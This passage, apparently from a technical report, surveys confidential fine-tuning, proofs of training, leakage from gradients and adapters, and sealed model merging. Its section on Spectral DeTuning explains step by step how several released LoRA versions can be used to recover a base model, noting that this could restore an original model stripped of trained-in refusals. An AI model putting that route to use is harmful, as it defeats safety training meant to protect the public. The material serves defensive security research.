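*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids these exchanges by keeping the whole computation encrypted. The client needs only the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the server does the rest. Fine-tuning a two-layer model on 16 examples took 650 seconds, eight times faster than earlier work, but large models have dozens of much wider layers. The analysis covers only what the server could learn about the data, so a developer would still have to work out what a client could learn about the model.

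#### Splitting the computation

In secure multi-party computation, two parties each hold random-looking shares of every number and calculate together without seeing the real values. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) describes the hospital's problem as a two-party one, where one party has private weights and the other has private data, and notes that using this method directly is inefficient.

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole training step this way, including the gradients. Its accuracy on four tasks differed from that of ordinary training by 0.3–1.7 percentage points. On one of these tasks, it ran 3.5 times as fast as *SecP-Tuning* and 26 times as fast as full fine-tuning under multi-party computation.

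The experiments used RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters, and kept only the adapter and the data secret. Because the base weights are public, each party can multiply its own shares by them without contacting the other. Hiding the base weights would require communication for those multiplications too. The method assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that a helper supplying random numbers colludes with neither.

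### Checking that the provider did the work

A hospital might agree to let the developer see its data, perhaps after removing names, but still doubt that it got the training it paid for. A provider could save money by skipping steps or using a cheaper base model.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces such proofs for LoRA training of models with up to 13 billion parameters. For a training step on one example, proving took 122–249 seconds on an A100 GPU. The cryptographic commitments, which fix the secret numbers so that the prover can't change them later, took another 156–554 seconds. For the slowest model, the total is more than 13 minutes per step, or about nine days for 1,000 steps. Verification took less than four seconds.

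*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, which take 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, with 2,048 tokens. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove.

A proof covers only the statement its designers choose. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the statement is about the score that a committed set of weights achieves on given text, sometimes compared with an earlier version. With such a proof, the hospital could confirm that the new model scores better on that text, but not that the provider trained it on every record.

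#### Spot checks with AFTUNE

AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, needs much less computation because its enclave repeats only a sample of the work. It divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and the provider sends the customer hashes of each block's inputs and outputs. The customer picks random blocks for the enclave to check only after training, so the provider must commit to its results before it knows which ones will be checked.

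This made LoRA training take 13–17% longer for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The provider had to store 115–152 GB of intermediate results for every 2,048 examples, and checking a block took 34–41 seconds in an enclave with 16 GB of memory.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how it cheated. The following estimates are for full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, with 128 blocks.

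| What the provider did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50% |

Checking 5% covers about seven blocks and takes roughly six minutes. AFTUNE can therefore detect skipped work quickly, but it is a weak defence against a small, deliberate change unless the customer checks nearly everything.

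### How the methods compare

The table shows how each method would serve a hospital with a closed base model.

| Method | Hides the base from the hospital | Hides the records from the provider | Proves or checks the training | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frikha and colleagues | Yes, if the disguise holds | Yes, if the disguise holds | No | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Frery and colleagues | No | Yes | No | 1 billion |
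| Zhang and colleagues | Not the embedding layer; the rest not analysed | Yes | No | Two layers |
| Xie and colleagues | No, the base is public | Yes | No | About 355 million |
| Liao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, every step | 13 billion |
| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | Yes | No | Yes, by sampling | 14 billion |

For a large closed model, sealed GPUs are the only practical way to hide both the weights and the records. They also remove the need for a separate proof of the training, as long as the attestation is genuine and both sides have checked the program.

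### What training signals reveal

Some of the numbers that engineers normally monitor during training reveal private information. Xie and colleagues tested what a data owner could learn about a private adapter from the intermediate results that earlier protocols returned. The attacker knew the public base model and trained a new adapter to reproduce those results. A copy trained on one layer's output for a single batch of 32 examples matched the original on 99.2% of test inputs.

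Logits, the model's raw scores for each possible answer, gave about 94% agreement, but on three of the four tasks a model that the data owner trained alone already reached up to 92.2%. On the hardest task the attack reached 83–93%, compared with at most 72% for the data owner's own model. The attacker had to add sentences to the training batches to get much from logits. Showing results only occasionally is no defence, since one step was enough.

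A hospital without the base model couldn't copy the adapter this way, but the enclave must still keep each layer's results inside, because they can expose the base weights.

Gradients can expose both parties. Suppose a layer receives the input *x* for one token, and *g* is the error signal that training sends back to it. The gradients of the two LoRA matrices are, up to a constant,

for B: *g*(A*x*)ᵀ  and for A: (Bᵀ*g*)*x*ᵀ.

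Every row of the second gradient is a multiple of *x*. Anyone who sees this gradient knows the layer's input except for its scale, and in an early layer this can reveal the word. Larger batches mix many tokens, which makes them harder to separate. The error signal has also passed back through the base weights, so a long record of gradients would contain information about those weights.

The average loss for a whole batch reveals far less, because it is a single number. The loss for each example is riskier to release, because if the hospital could choose any text and see its loss, it could learn the probability the model assigns to that text, which would help it train an imitation. A sensible rule is to release rounded averages to both sides and keep everything else in the enclave. The developer's engineers would then have to diagnose most faults with made-up records.

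### Exporting the adapter or keeping it sealed

After training, the enclave can encrypt the adapter for use with the sealed base model, or release an unencrypted copy to one of the parties.

Nobody appears to have measured how much a single adapter reveals about a secret base model. The adapter can't contain the whole base, since it may be only 1/256 the size. The method in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) needs several complete fine-tuned models, so it doesn't work on adapters alone. But an adapter does reveal part of the architecture. Li and colleagues' adapter for Qwen3-0.6B has 392 matrices across 28 layers, and their shapes give the dimensions of the base matrices they modify. The formula for A's gradient also shows that training builds A's changes out of the layer's inputs. The base computed those inputs from the records, so the adapter file keeps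 some trace of both the base and the records.

There is more evidence that an adapter reveals information about its training data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify the subject area of the data from the fine-tuned model alone. The classifier worked better with the model's activations and outputs than with statistics of the changed weights. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimated the number of examples used to fine-tune image generators.

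Neither result would matter much to a hospital whose use of medical records is no secret. Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, is more serious. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen such attacks on fine-tuned language models and strengthens several of them by comparing the tuned model with its base. With a closed model, outsiders can't make that comparison but the developer can, so the hospital has a strong reason not to let the developer have a readable copy of the tuned model.

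The hospital would gain little from its own copy of the adapter, because the adapter doesn't work without the closed base. Keeping the adapter sealed beside the base is the better default for both sides, although the hospital then can't move it to another provider unless the developer approves that provider's enclaves. If the base is public, the hospital should take the adapter, because it can then run the model itself.

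Sealing the adapter doesn't stop leaks through the model's answers. The tuned model might repeat a patient's details, so the hospital should decide who may query it. The developer may want to limit the number of queries so that nobody can collect enough answers to train a copy.

### Who can revoke or delete the adapter

Whoever controls the adapter's key controls the adapter's use, so the parties should agree on who will control the key before training. They can share control by splitting the key. The enclave generates two random 32-byte numbers, XORs them to make the key, and sends one number to each party's key service. A serving enclave needs both numbers to decrypt the adapter, and either one alone reveals nothing about the key.

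The hospital can then delete the adapter by destroying its own number, even if the developer keeps every encrypted copy. The developer can do the same with its number if the hospital breaks the contract. Either party could also destroy its number by accident, so each needs a protected backup. To delete the adapter deliberately, a party must destroy its backup too.

As with a base model, withdrawing the key doesn't stop a server that is already running unless its loader needs regular permission to continue. Here, both parties would have to give that permission. Li and colleagues' service limits how long each session lasts, and the adapter's owner can withhold the key from a machine that restarts with outdated software.

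Other methods divide this power differently. In Frery and colleagues' system, the hospital holds the readable adapter and can delete it on its own. In Xie and colleagues' system, the model's owner gets the adapter at the end, and the hospital can't take it back. Zhang and colleagues leave the updated weights on the server, encrypted under the client's key, so neither side can use them alone, but every answer requires slow encrypted computation.

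The developer also controls the adapter indirectly, because retiring the base model makes the adapter useless. The hospital would then have to train a new adapter on the replacement, so it should keep its training set and ask for a contract that requires advance notice.

If a patient asks the hospital to delete their data, destroying the record doesn't remove its influence from the adapter. The most reliable remedy is to train a new adapter without that record and destroy the old key. The hospital could save money by handling several requests in one training run, if the law allows the delay.

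## Merging models whose weights are sealed

An enclave could combine the weights of two sealed 70-billion-parameter models in about a minute, so secure hardware adds little time to merging. Agreeing on who controls the merged model is harder, and so is preventing people from recovering the original models from it.

People usually merge models to combine their skills without more training. If two companies have fine-tuned the same base model, one on medical text and the other on legal text, a merged model can often handle both subjects, and neither company has to show the other its data.

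### The arithmetic of a merge

The simplest merge is a weighted average of the two models, number by number. Another method, task arithmetic, adds up what each company's fine-tuning changed. If W₀ is the base and W₁ and W₂ are the fine-tuned models, the merged weights are

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀).

*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to describe merging in general. The scales λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each model counts. If they add up to 1, the base cancels out and the formula becomes a weighted average, which doesn't require a copy of the base.

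Fine-tuning may move the same weight up in one model and down in another, and adding those changes then cancels part of what each model learned. TIES, a widely used method, handles this in three steps. First, it drops each model's small changes, typically keeping only the largest 20%, according to *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024). Then, for each weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction.

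The table applies all three methods to three made-up weights. The sum uses scales of 1, and TIES drops changes smaller than 0.03.

| | Base | Medical model | Legal model | Equal average | Sum of changes | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Weight B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Weight C | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.25 | −0.315 | −0.33 | −0.38 |

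TIES drops the medical model's tiny change to weight B. For weight C, it keeps the medical model's larger downward change and discards the legal model's change.

These methods need models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same base. Otherwise the numbers in matching positions may do unrelated jobs.

Merging usually reduces quality, especially with many models. In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) merged image classifiers built on ViT-B/32. Average accuracy fell from about 85% with two models to 63% with seven. The best scales also vary, so people usually try several and test each result.

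### Why the parents have to be readable together

Each merged weight depends on the matching weight in every parent model, so the merging program has to read every parent's weights. Most merging methods load all the models into memory at once, according to the survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024). Loading a 70-billion-parameter base model and two fine-tuned versions of it takes 420 GB at two bytes per weight.

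A plain sum doesn't need this much memory, because the program can process the files one matrix at a time. Three copies of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix take about 400 MB. TIES needs an extra pass through each model to find the cut-off for the largest 20% of changes, but it can also work in pieces.

The merge therefore fits in an ordinary CPU enclave. At the 13.9 GB a second that Asad and Grunseid measured for one processor core, decrypting 420 GB takes 30 seconds and encrypting the 140 GB result takes 10. The additions take negligible time by comparison. Only testing the merged model needs a GPU, and each set of scales the owners want to test requires another load over the slow encrypted link.

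### A merge inside one enclave

No research paper appears to describe a system that merges sealed models in an enclave. The procedure below is built from standard key release, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Agree on the recipe.** The owners sign a record with hashes of the merging program, the base and both fine-tuned models. The record also sets the merging method, the scales the program may try and the rules for using the result.
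2. **Release the keys.** As in the hospital's training job, each owner checks the enclave before releasing the key to its model. If another company owns the base and the method needs it, that company has to approve the program and release its key too.
3. **Merge and test.** The enclave decrypts the models, tries the permitted scales and tests each result on questions from both owners. It gives out only the scores.
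4. **Seal the result.** The enclave encrypts the chosen model under a new data key, then erases the parents and the rejected merges.

The limits on the scales prevent an obvious abuse. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, the "merged" model would be a copy of the second company's model, which the first company could then use under the shared rules.

#### Rules that satisfy both owners

The merged model contains work from both companies, so its rules should be at least as strict as each parent's. If one owner allows its model to run only in guarded data centres and the other allows use only until the end of 2027, the merged model needs both restrictions. Some rules are incompatible. If one owner accepts only Intel processors and the other only AMD's, no server could run the merged model, so the program should compare the rules before it asks for any keys.

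The owners can enforce the combined rules by splitting the merged model's new key between their key services, so that either owner can end the model's use. The hospital and developer could do the same for a jointly owned adapter. Destroying a parent model's key would not stop the merged model from being used, because the merged file doesn't depend on that key.

Splitting the key among the owners of the parent models becomes awkward when there are many of them. If ten companies each hold part of the key, all ten have to approve every change to the serving software. If each company's key service is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all ten are available at once only 99% of the time. New servers then couldn't start for a total of nearly four days a year, compared with about nine hours for a single owner.

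A merged model can also be merged again, so its signed record has to list all the model's ancestors. Otherwise, a second merge could drop restrictions that the first one respected. If one owner later withdraws, the others can repeat the merge without that owner's model, as long as they have kept their own sealed originals.

### Folding in an adapter or keeping it separate

Adding a LoRA adapter to its base is the simplest kind of merge and the easiest to avoid. The table compares merging the adapter with keeping it separate, for a 70 GB base with adapters 1/256 its size.

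| | Folded into the base | Kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| New data for each version | 70 GB | 0.27 GB |
| Fifty versions | 3.5 TB | 84 GB, including the base |
| Extra arithmetic for each token | None | A little in every adapted layer |
| Enclave that needs the base's key | The merging enclave | The serving enclave |
| Switching to another version | Load a full model | Load or select an adapter |

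Folding an adapter into the model's weights makes sense for one heavily used version, because a separate adapter needs extra GPU operations, which sealing can make slower to launch. For many lightly used versions, keeping the adapters separate should save enough memory and loading time to outweigh the added delay.

#### Merging adapters without the base

Two owners can merge their adapters without unsealing the base at all. The merged change to a weight matrix is

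λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂.

Placing the two scaled B matrices side by side, and the two A matrices one above the other, gives a single adapter that produces this change. Two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter, still only 1/128 the size of the weight matrix it modifies. The merging enclave needs the keys to the two adapters but not the key to the base.

The program must not average the A and B matrices separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B₁ = 1, A₁ = 2, B₂ = 3 and A₂ = 4. The two changes are B₁A₁ = 2 and B₂A₂ = 12, and their average is 7. Averaging the matrices first gives 2 × 3 = 6.

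TIES drops individual changes from the full product BA, so what remains usually can't be stored as two small matrices. The resulting file is then as large as the weight matrix, but the owners still don't need the base model to make it.

A server can also skip the merge, apply both adapters to each input, and add their scaled outputs. This gives the same result as the combined adapter, up to rounding. Each owner keeps a separate key, and if one withdraws, the server can drop that owner's adapter without rebuilding anything. For sealed models this is usually the better choice, unless the owners want a merging method such as TIES.

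### What an exported merge gives away

A readable merged model can reveal its parents, because anyone can reverse a sum if they know the other numbers in it. Someone who knows both models' changes and both scales can recover the base:

W₀ = W − λ₁(W₁ − W₀) − λ₂(W₂ − W₀).

For weight A in the earlier table, subtracting the two changes (0.10 and 0.04) from the sum (0.64) gives the original weight, 0.50. A hospital that has a readable copy of its adapter can calculate the developer's base in the same way if it can also read the folded model.

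Averaging two models lets each owner work out the other's weights. The medical company knows that its own value for weight A is 0.60 and that the average is 0.57, so the legal company's value must be 2 × 0.57 − 0.60 = 0.54. It can repeat this for every weight. With three parent models, any two owners could work out the third's weights by pooling their own.

Someone who has none of the parents may still be able to recover them from repeated exports. Three merges of the same two models, made with suitably different known scales, give three equations for three unknowns: the base and the two sets of changes. Rounding makes the answers slightly inexact, but models usually tolerate such small errors. An owner who lets a partner try out several readable merges therefore takes a much larger risk than one who exports a single merge.

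TIES discards some changes, so the merged weights don't reveal them. For example, the legal company's change to weight C doesn't affect the merged value. But TIES exposes much of the base model directly. If it keeps 20% of the changes from each of two models, it alters at most 40% of the weights and leaves at least 60% at their base values. A second TIES merge from the same base would help to identify these unaltered weights, because weights that neither merge altered would match in both files.

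The safest rule is to keep every merged model sealed and let its owners use it only through approved servers. If they want to export one, they have to decide whether they would accept exposing the parent models' weights as well.

### Recovering a base from several fine-tuned models

Subtraction needs a readable copy of the changes, but an attacker with enough related models can recover the base model without one. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* introduced Spectral DeTuning, an attack on base models whose owners had released several versions with LoRA adapters folded into the weights. Each released matrix is the same base matrix plus a different low-rank change, and the attack separates the base from the changes.

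1. Average all the released matrices as a first guess at the base.
2. Subtract the guess from each released matrix, and keep only the strongest low-rank part of the difference as an estimate of that adapter's change.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its own released matrix, and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat until the guess settles.

The attacker doesn't need to run the models, have any training data or know the adapters' ranks in advance. Subtracting one released matrix from another removes the base and leaves a matrix whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. By comparing many pairs, the researchers worked out the ranks correctly in every combination they tested.

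| Base model | Fine-tuned versions used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | Internal values almost identical to the original's |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5, from a public marketplace | Image difference of 0.009, compared with 0.514 for a fine-tuned version |
| Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 12 | Very similar text to the original's |
| Mistral-7B, after preference training | 8 | Very similar text to the original's |

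The image difference is a standard measure on which identical pictures score zero. For Mistral-7B, the attack takes less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs.

Exposing a fine-tuned model's weights is already a serious loss, so recovering its base model matters most when the base is more dangerous or more valuable than the fine-tuned version. For example, a developer might use LoRA to train a model to refuse harmful requests, then release only the safer versions. Someone with several of those versions could recover the original model, which lacks the refusals. The researchers did not attack fully fine-tuned models, which they expected to be harder, and the largest model they tested is small by current standards. However, the method does not depend on the model's size, and it treats each layer separately.

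In 2024 the researchers knew of no defence. LoREnc, the scheme that removes the strongest parts of the base and puts them in its adapters, is the only later work that appears to address the attack directly. Ahn and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion and found that the recovered base stayed far from the original even when the attacker had collected many adapters. Two simpler ways of choosing what to remove failed. Ahn and colleagues report these results only as a chart of weight error, so it is hard to judge how well the recovered model would work.

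LoREnc also depends on its enclave, because a customer who had keys for several adapters and could read the restored weights would have everything needed to run Spectral DeTuning. Keeping the adapters separate and never releasing a readable folded model is simpler and prevents the attack.

### Merging weights that stay hidden

Some models can be merged without any machine reading the parent models' weights. Many methods of hiding numbers still allow them to be added, so an untrusted computer can average the hidden weights and pass the result, still hidden, to someone who can reveal it.

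Suppose both owners disguise their weights by multiplying them by the same secret matrix P. The sum of the disguised models is

W₁P + W₂P = (W₁ + W₂)P,

which is the disguised sum. The owners can undo P afterwards. Since both know P, this hides the models from the computer doing the merge but not from each other, and a public base may help an outsider work out P.

Additive secret sharing gives stronger protection. Each owner splits every weight into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers. For weight A, the medical company could split 0.60 into 5.13 and −4.53, and the legal company could split 0.54 into −2.20 and 2.74. The first server adds its numbers to get 2.93, and the second gets −1.79. The two totals add up to 1.14, and half of that is 0.57, the correct average. A real system would use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that neither server could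 learn anything about the owners' weights from its own numbers. If the two servers pool the numbers they received, they can recover each owner's weights.

With additive encryption, a computer can add two encrypted numbers to get the encrypted sum, and can multiply an encrypted number by a known scale. Together, these operations are enough for task arithmetic. They are much slower than ordinary arithmetic, but a merge happens once and needs only a few operations per weight.

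Trimming and sign votes are harder because the program has to compare numbers as well as add them. A server with only one share of a weight can't determine the size or sign of that weight's change.

| How the owners hide the weights | Averages and sums | Trimming and sign votes |
|---|---|---|
| The same secret reordering | Work | Work |
| The same secret mixing matrix | Work | Fail, because each new number blends several weights |
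| Additive secret sharing | Work | Need extra exchanges between the servers |
| Additive encryption | Work | Need decryption or a more powerful scheme |
| A different disguise for each model | Fail | Fail |

*Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) also separates simple averages from methods such as TIES, but it does so because those methods often use nonlinear operations, which make privacy harder to analyse. The owners could get part of the benefit of TIES by trimming their own changes before hiding them, since trimming doesn't depend on the other model. Only the sign vote would then need special treatment.

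#### A published private merge

*Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (Alipour and Amiri, 2026) describes the closest published system, which is part of a proposed market for training data. Each seller fine-tunes a shared base model on its own data. To estimate how much each dataset would help before paying for it, a buyer tests merged models instead of training a new model on every combination of datasets. Random masks hide the individual models, so the buyer sees only their sum.

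The buyer has to compare merges with and without each seller, which creates the subtraction problem again. Subtracting a merge of sellers A and B from a merge of A, B and C leaves C's change to the base, multiplied by a known scale. A buyer that supplied the base could then rebuild C's model. Alipour and Amiri add a step to their protocol to prevent this. Fully comparing ten sellers involves 1,024 combinations, but they show that a random sample can give an estimate.

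Their buyer ends up with readable merged models, so the system doesn't provide custody of the result. Two owners who wanted custody could combine hidden weights only inside a sealed server. The parents would never be readable together, so someone who later broke into the server would get the merged model but not the parents directly. This is worth the effort mainly when the parents are much more valuable than the merged model. Otherwise, merging in the enclave is simpler and allows any method.

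### Released weights that resist merging

An owner of sealed weights can block unwanted merges by withholding the key. That doesn't work for weights published in readable form, so several research groups have tried to alter such weights to make the model work alone but fail when merged. Most of these methods exploit the case in the last row of the table above, where each model has a different disguise.

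#### PaRaMS and Merge-Lock

PaRaMS, the method in *Disrupting Model Merging*, reorders the units inside some of a model's layers and adjusts the next matrix to match. It also multiplies parts of the attention layers by random numbers and divides the corresponding parts by the same numbers. These changes leave the model's outputs the same, but its weights no longer line up with those of other models from the same base.

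Wei and colleagues merged a protected digit classifier with six other models. The merged model's accuracy on digits was 7%, compared with 84% without protection. They then simulated an attacker who knew the protection method and had the public base model. Rearranging and rescaling the protected weights to match the base as closely as possible raised the merged model's accuracy to 80%. Setting a random 10% of the weights to zero reduced the accuracy after this attack to 64%, but also lowered the unmerged classifier's accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%.

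In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present Merge-Lock, a stronger disguise that multiplies pairs of attention matrices by secret invertible matrices, which cancel out when the model runs. In one set of image tests, merged accuracy fell from an average of 78.1% to 3.8%, and trying to realign the weights raised it only to 5.4%. They describe PaRaMS as vulnerable to recovery of "up to 95%" of performance, but in their own tests accuracy recovered almost completely, to 77.8% from the original 78.1%.

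Their test of Merge-Lock was too weak because the attacker tried only rotations, which can't undo a general invertible matrix. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) tests a less restricted attack. Like the attacks on partitioned protection, it relies on the fact that fine-tuning changes a public base model very little. The attacker calculates the matrix that brings the protected weights closest to the base model's weights, then applies it to the protected weights to recover the fine-tuned model.

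They merged eight ViT-B/32 models, one of them protected, and measured accuracy on the protected model's task. The average without protection was 67.2%.

| Protection | Accuracy after merging | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| Merge-Lock | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| MergeGuard | 34.0% | 50.6% |
| Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning | 4.6% | 27.4% |

Combining PaRaMS with Merge-Lock didn't help, and the attack again restored 66.4%. The attack finds the combination of a protected matrix's columns that comes closest to the base, and mixing the columns with any invertible matrix leaves the same combinations available. This is probably why combining the two methods did no better. Results were similar for the language model Qwen2-7B, where Merge-Lock cut the average score from 49.1 to 2.3 and the attack brought it back to 49.0.

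Guo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the attack's error in the attention layers, but the bound is weak. It allows an error as large as the whole change made by fine-tuning, so it doesn't guarantee that the attack does better than using the public base model. The test scores are much better evidence that the attack works.

#### Changing the training instead

The remaining methods alter the model during fine-tuning, so there is no simple disguise to remove. MergeGuard spreads what the model has learned over many weights, then reverses part of the change in some of them. Chen and colleagues report that this cut the merged Gemma2 language model's score on maths problems from 69.6% to 1.5%. The protection was weaker in Guo and colleagues' tests, and it lowered the unmerged model's average accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3%. MergeGuard doesn't cover LoRA adapters.

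Guo and colleagues propose Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning, which pushes the attention weights further from the public base during training and then disguises them. It withstood their attack best and lowered standalone accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, they designed it specifically against that attack, so it still needs testing by someone trying to defeat it.

TRAP² also protects adapters. In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (January 2026), Jang, Kim and colleagues train an adapter to work at full strength (scale 1) and fail at other scales. At every training step, they adjust the weights to reduce the adapter's error at scale 1 and increase its error at a random other scale. Merging usually changes an adapter's scale (an equal average of eight adapters multiplies each by 1/8), so the protected adapter stops working.

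Existing disguises are unsuitable for adapters because they cancel out only if they change the full weights. When Jang and colleagues applied Merge-Lock to adapters, average accuracy fell from 88% to about 6% or less before any merging. PaRaMS left the adapters usable but barely affected the merge.

With TRAP², the adapters still averaged 88% accuracy on their own. Merging one protected adapter with seven others by task arithmetic gave 23.1%, compared with 48.3% when none were protected. But even without protection, merging helped little, since the base model scored 42.5%, only about six points lower. Protection had less effect with another merging method, CART, where accuracy fell from 49.6% to 41.3%.

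Attackers with training data did somewhat better by fine-tuning the merged model, which then reached 45.5% accuracy with protection and 56.9% without. When applied to full models instead of adapters, TRAP² cut accuracy after a merge from 50.0% to 28.5%. It also disrupted merges of adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, but Jang and colleagues say it needs testing on larger and more varied language models. Each training step took 1.72 times as long with TRAP², and they had to tune the protection's strength for each dataset.

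None of these methods stops people from copying or running the published model. They can also train a new model on its answers, without the protection, and merge that instead. Wei and colleagues did this and reached 82% accuracy after merging, almost the same as with an unprotected model. They argue that this approach is impractical because it takes more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, but it could still appeal to someone who lacks the original owner's labelled data.

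An owner who publishes protected weights may still want to approve some merges. Wang and colleagues suggest giving authorised users the secret matrices that restore the original weights. An owner could instead release those matrices only to a merging enclave. TRAP² has no such key, because the model learns its resistance to merging during training. An owner who uses TRAP² but might want to merge later should keep a sealed copy of an adapter trained without it.
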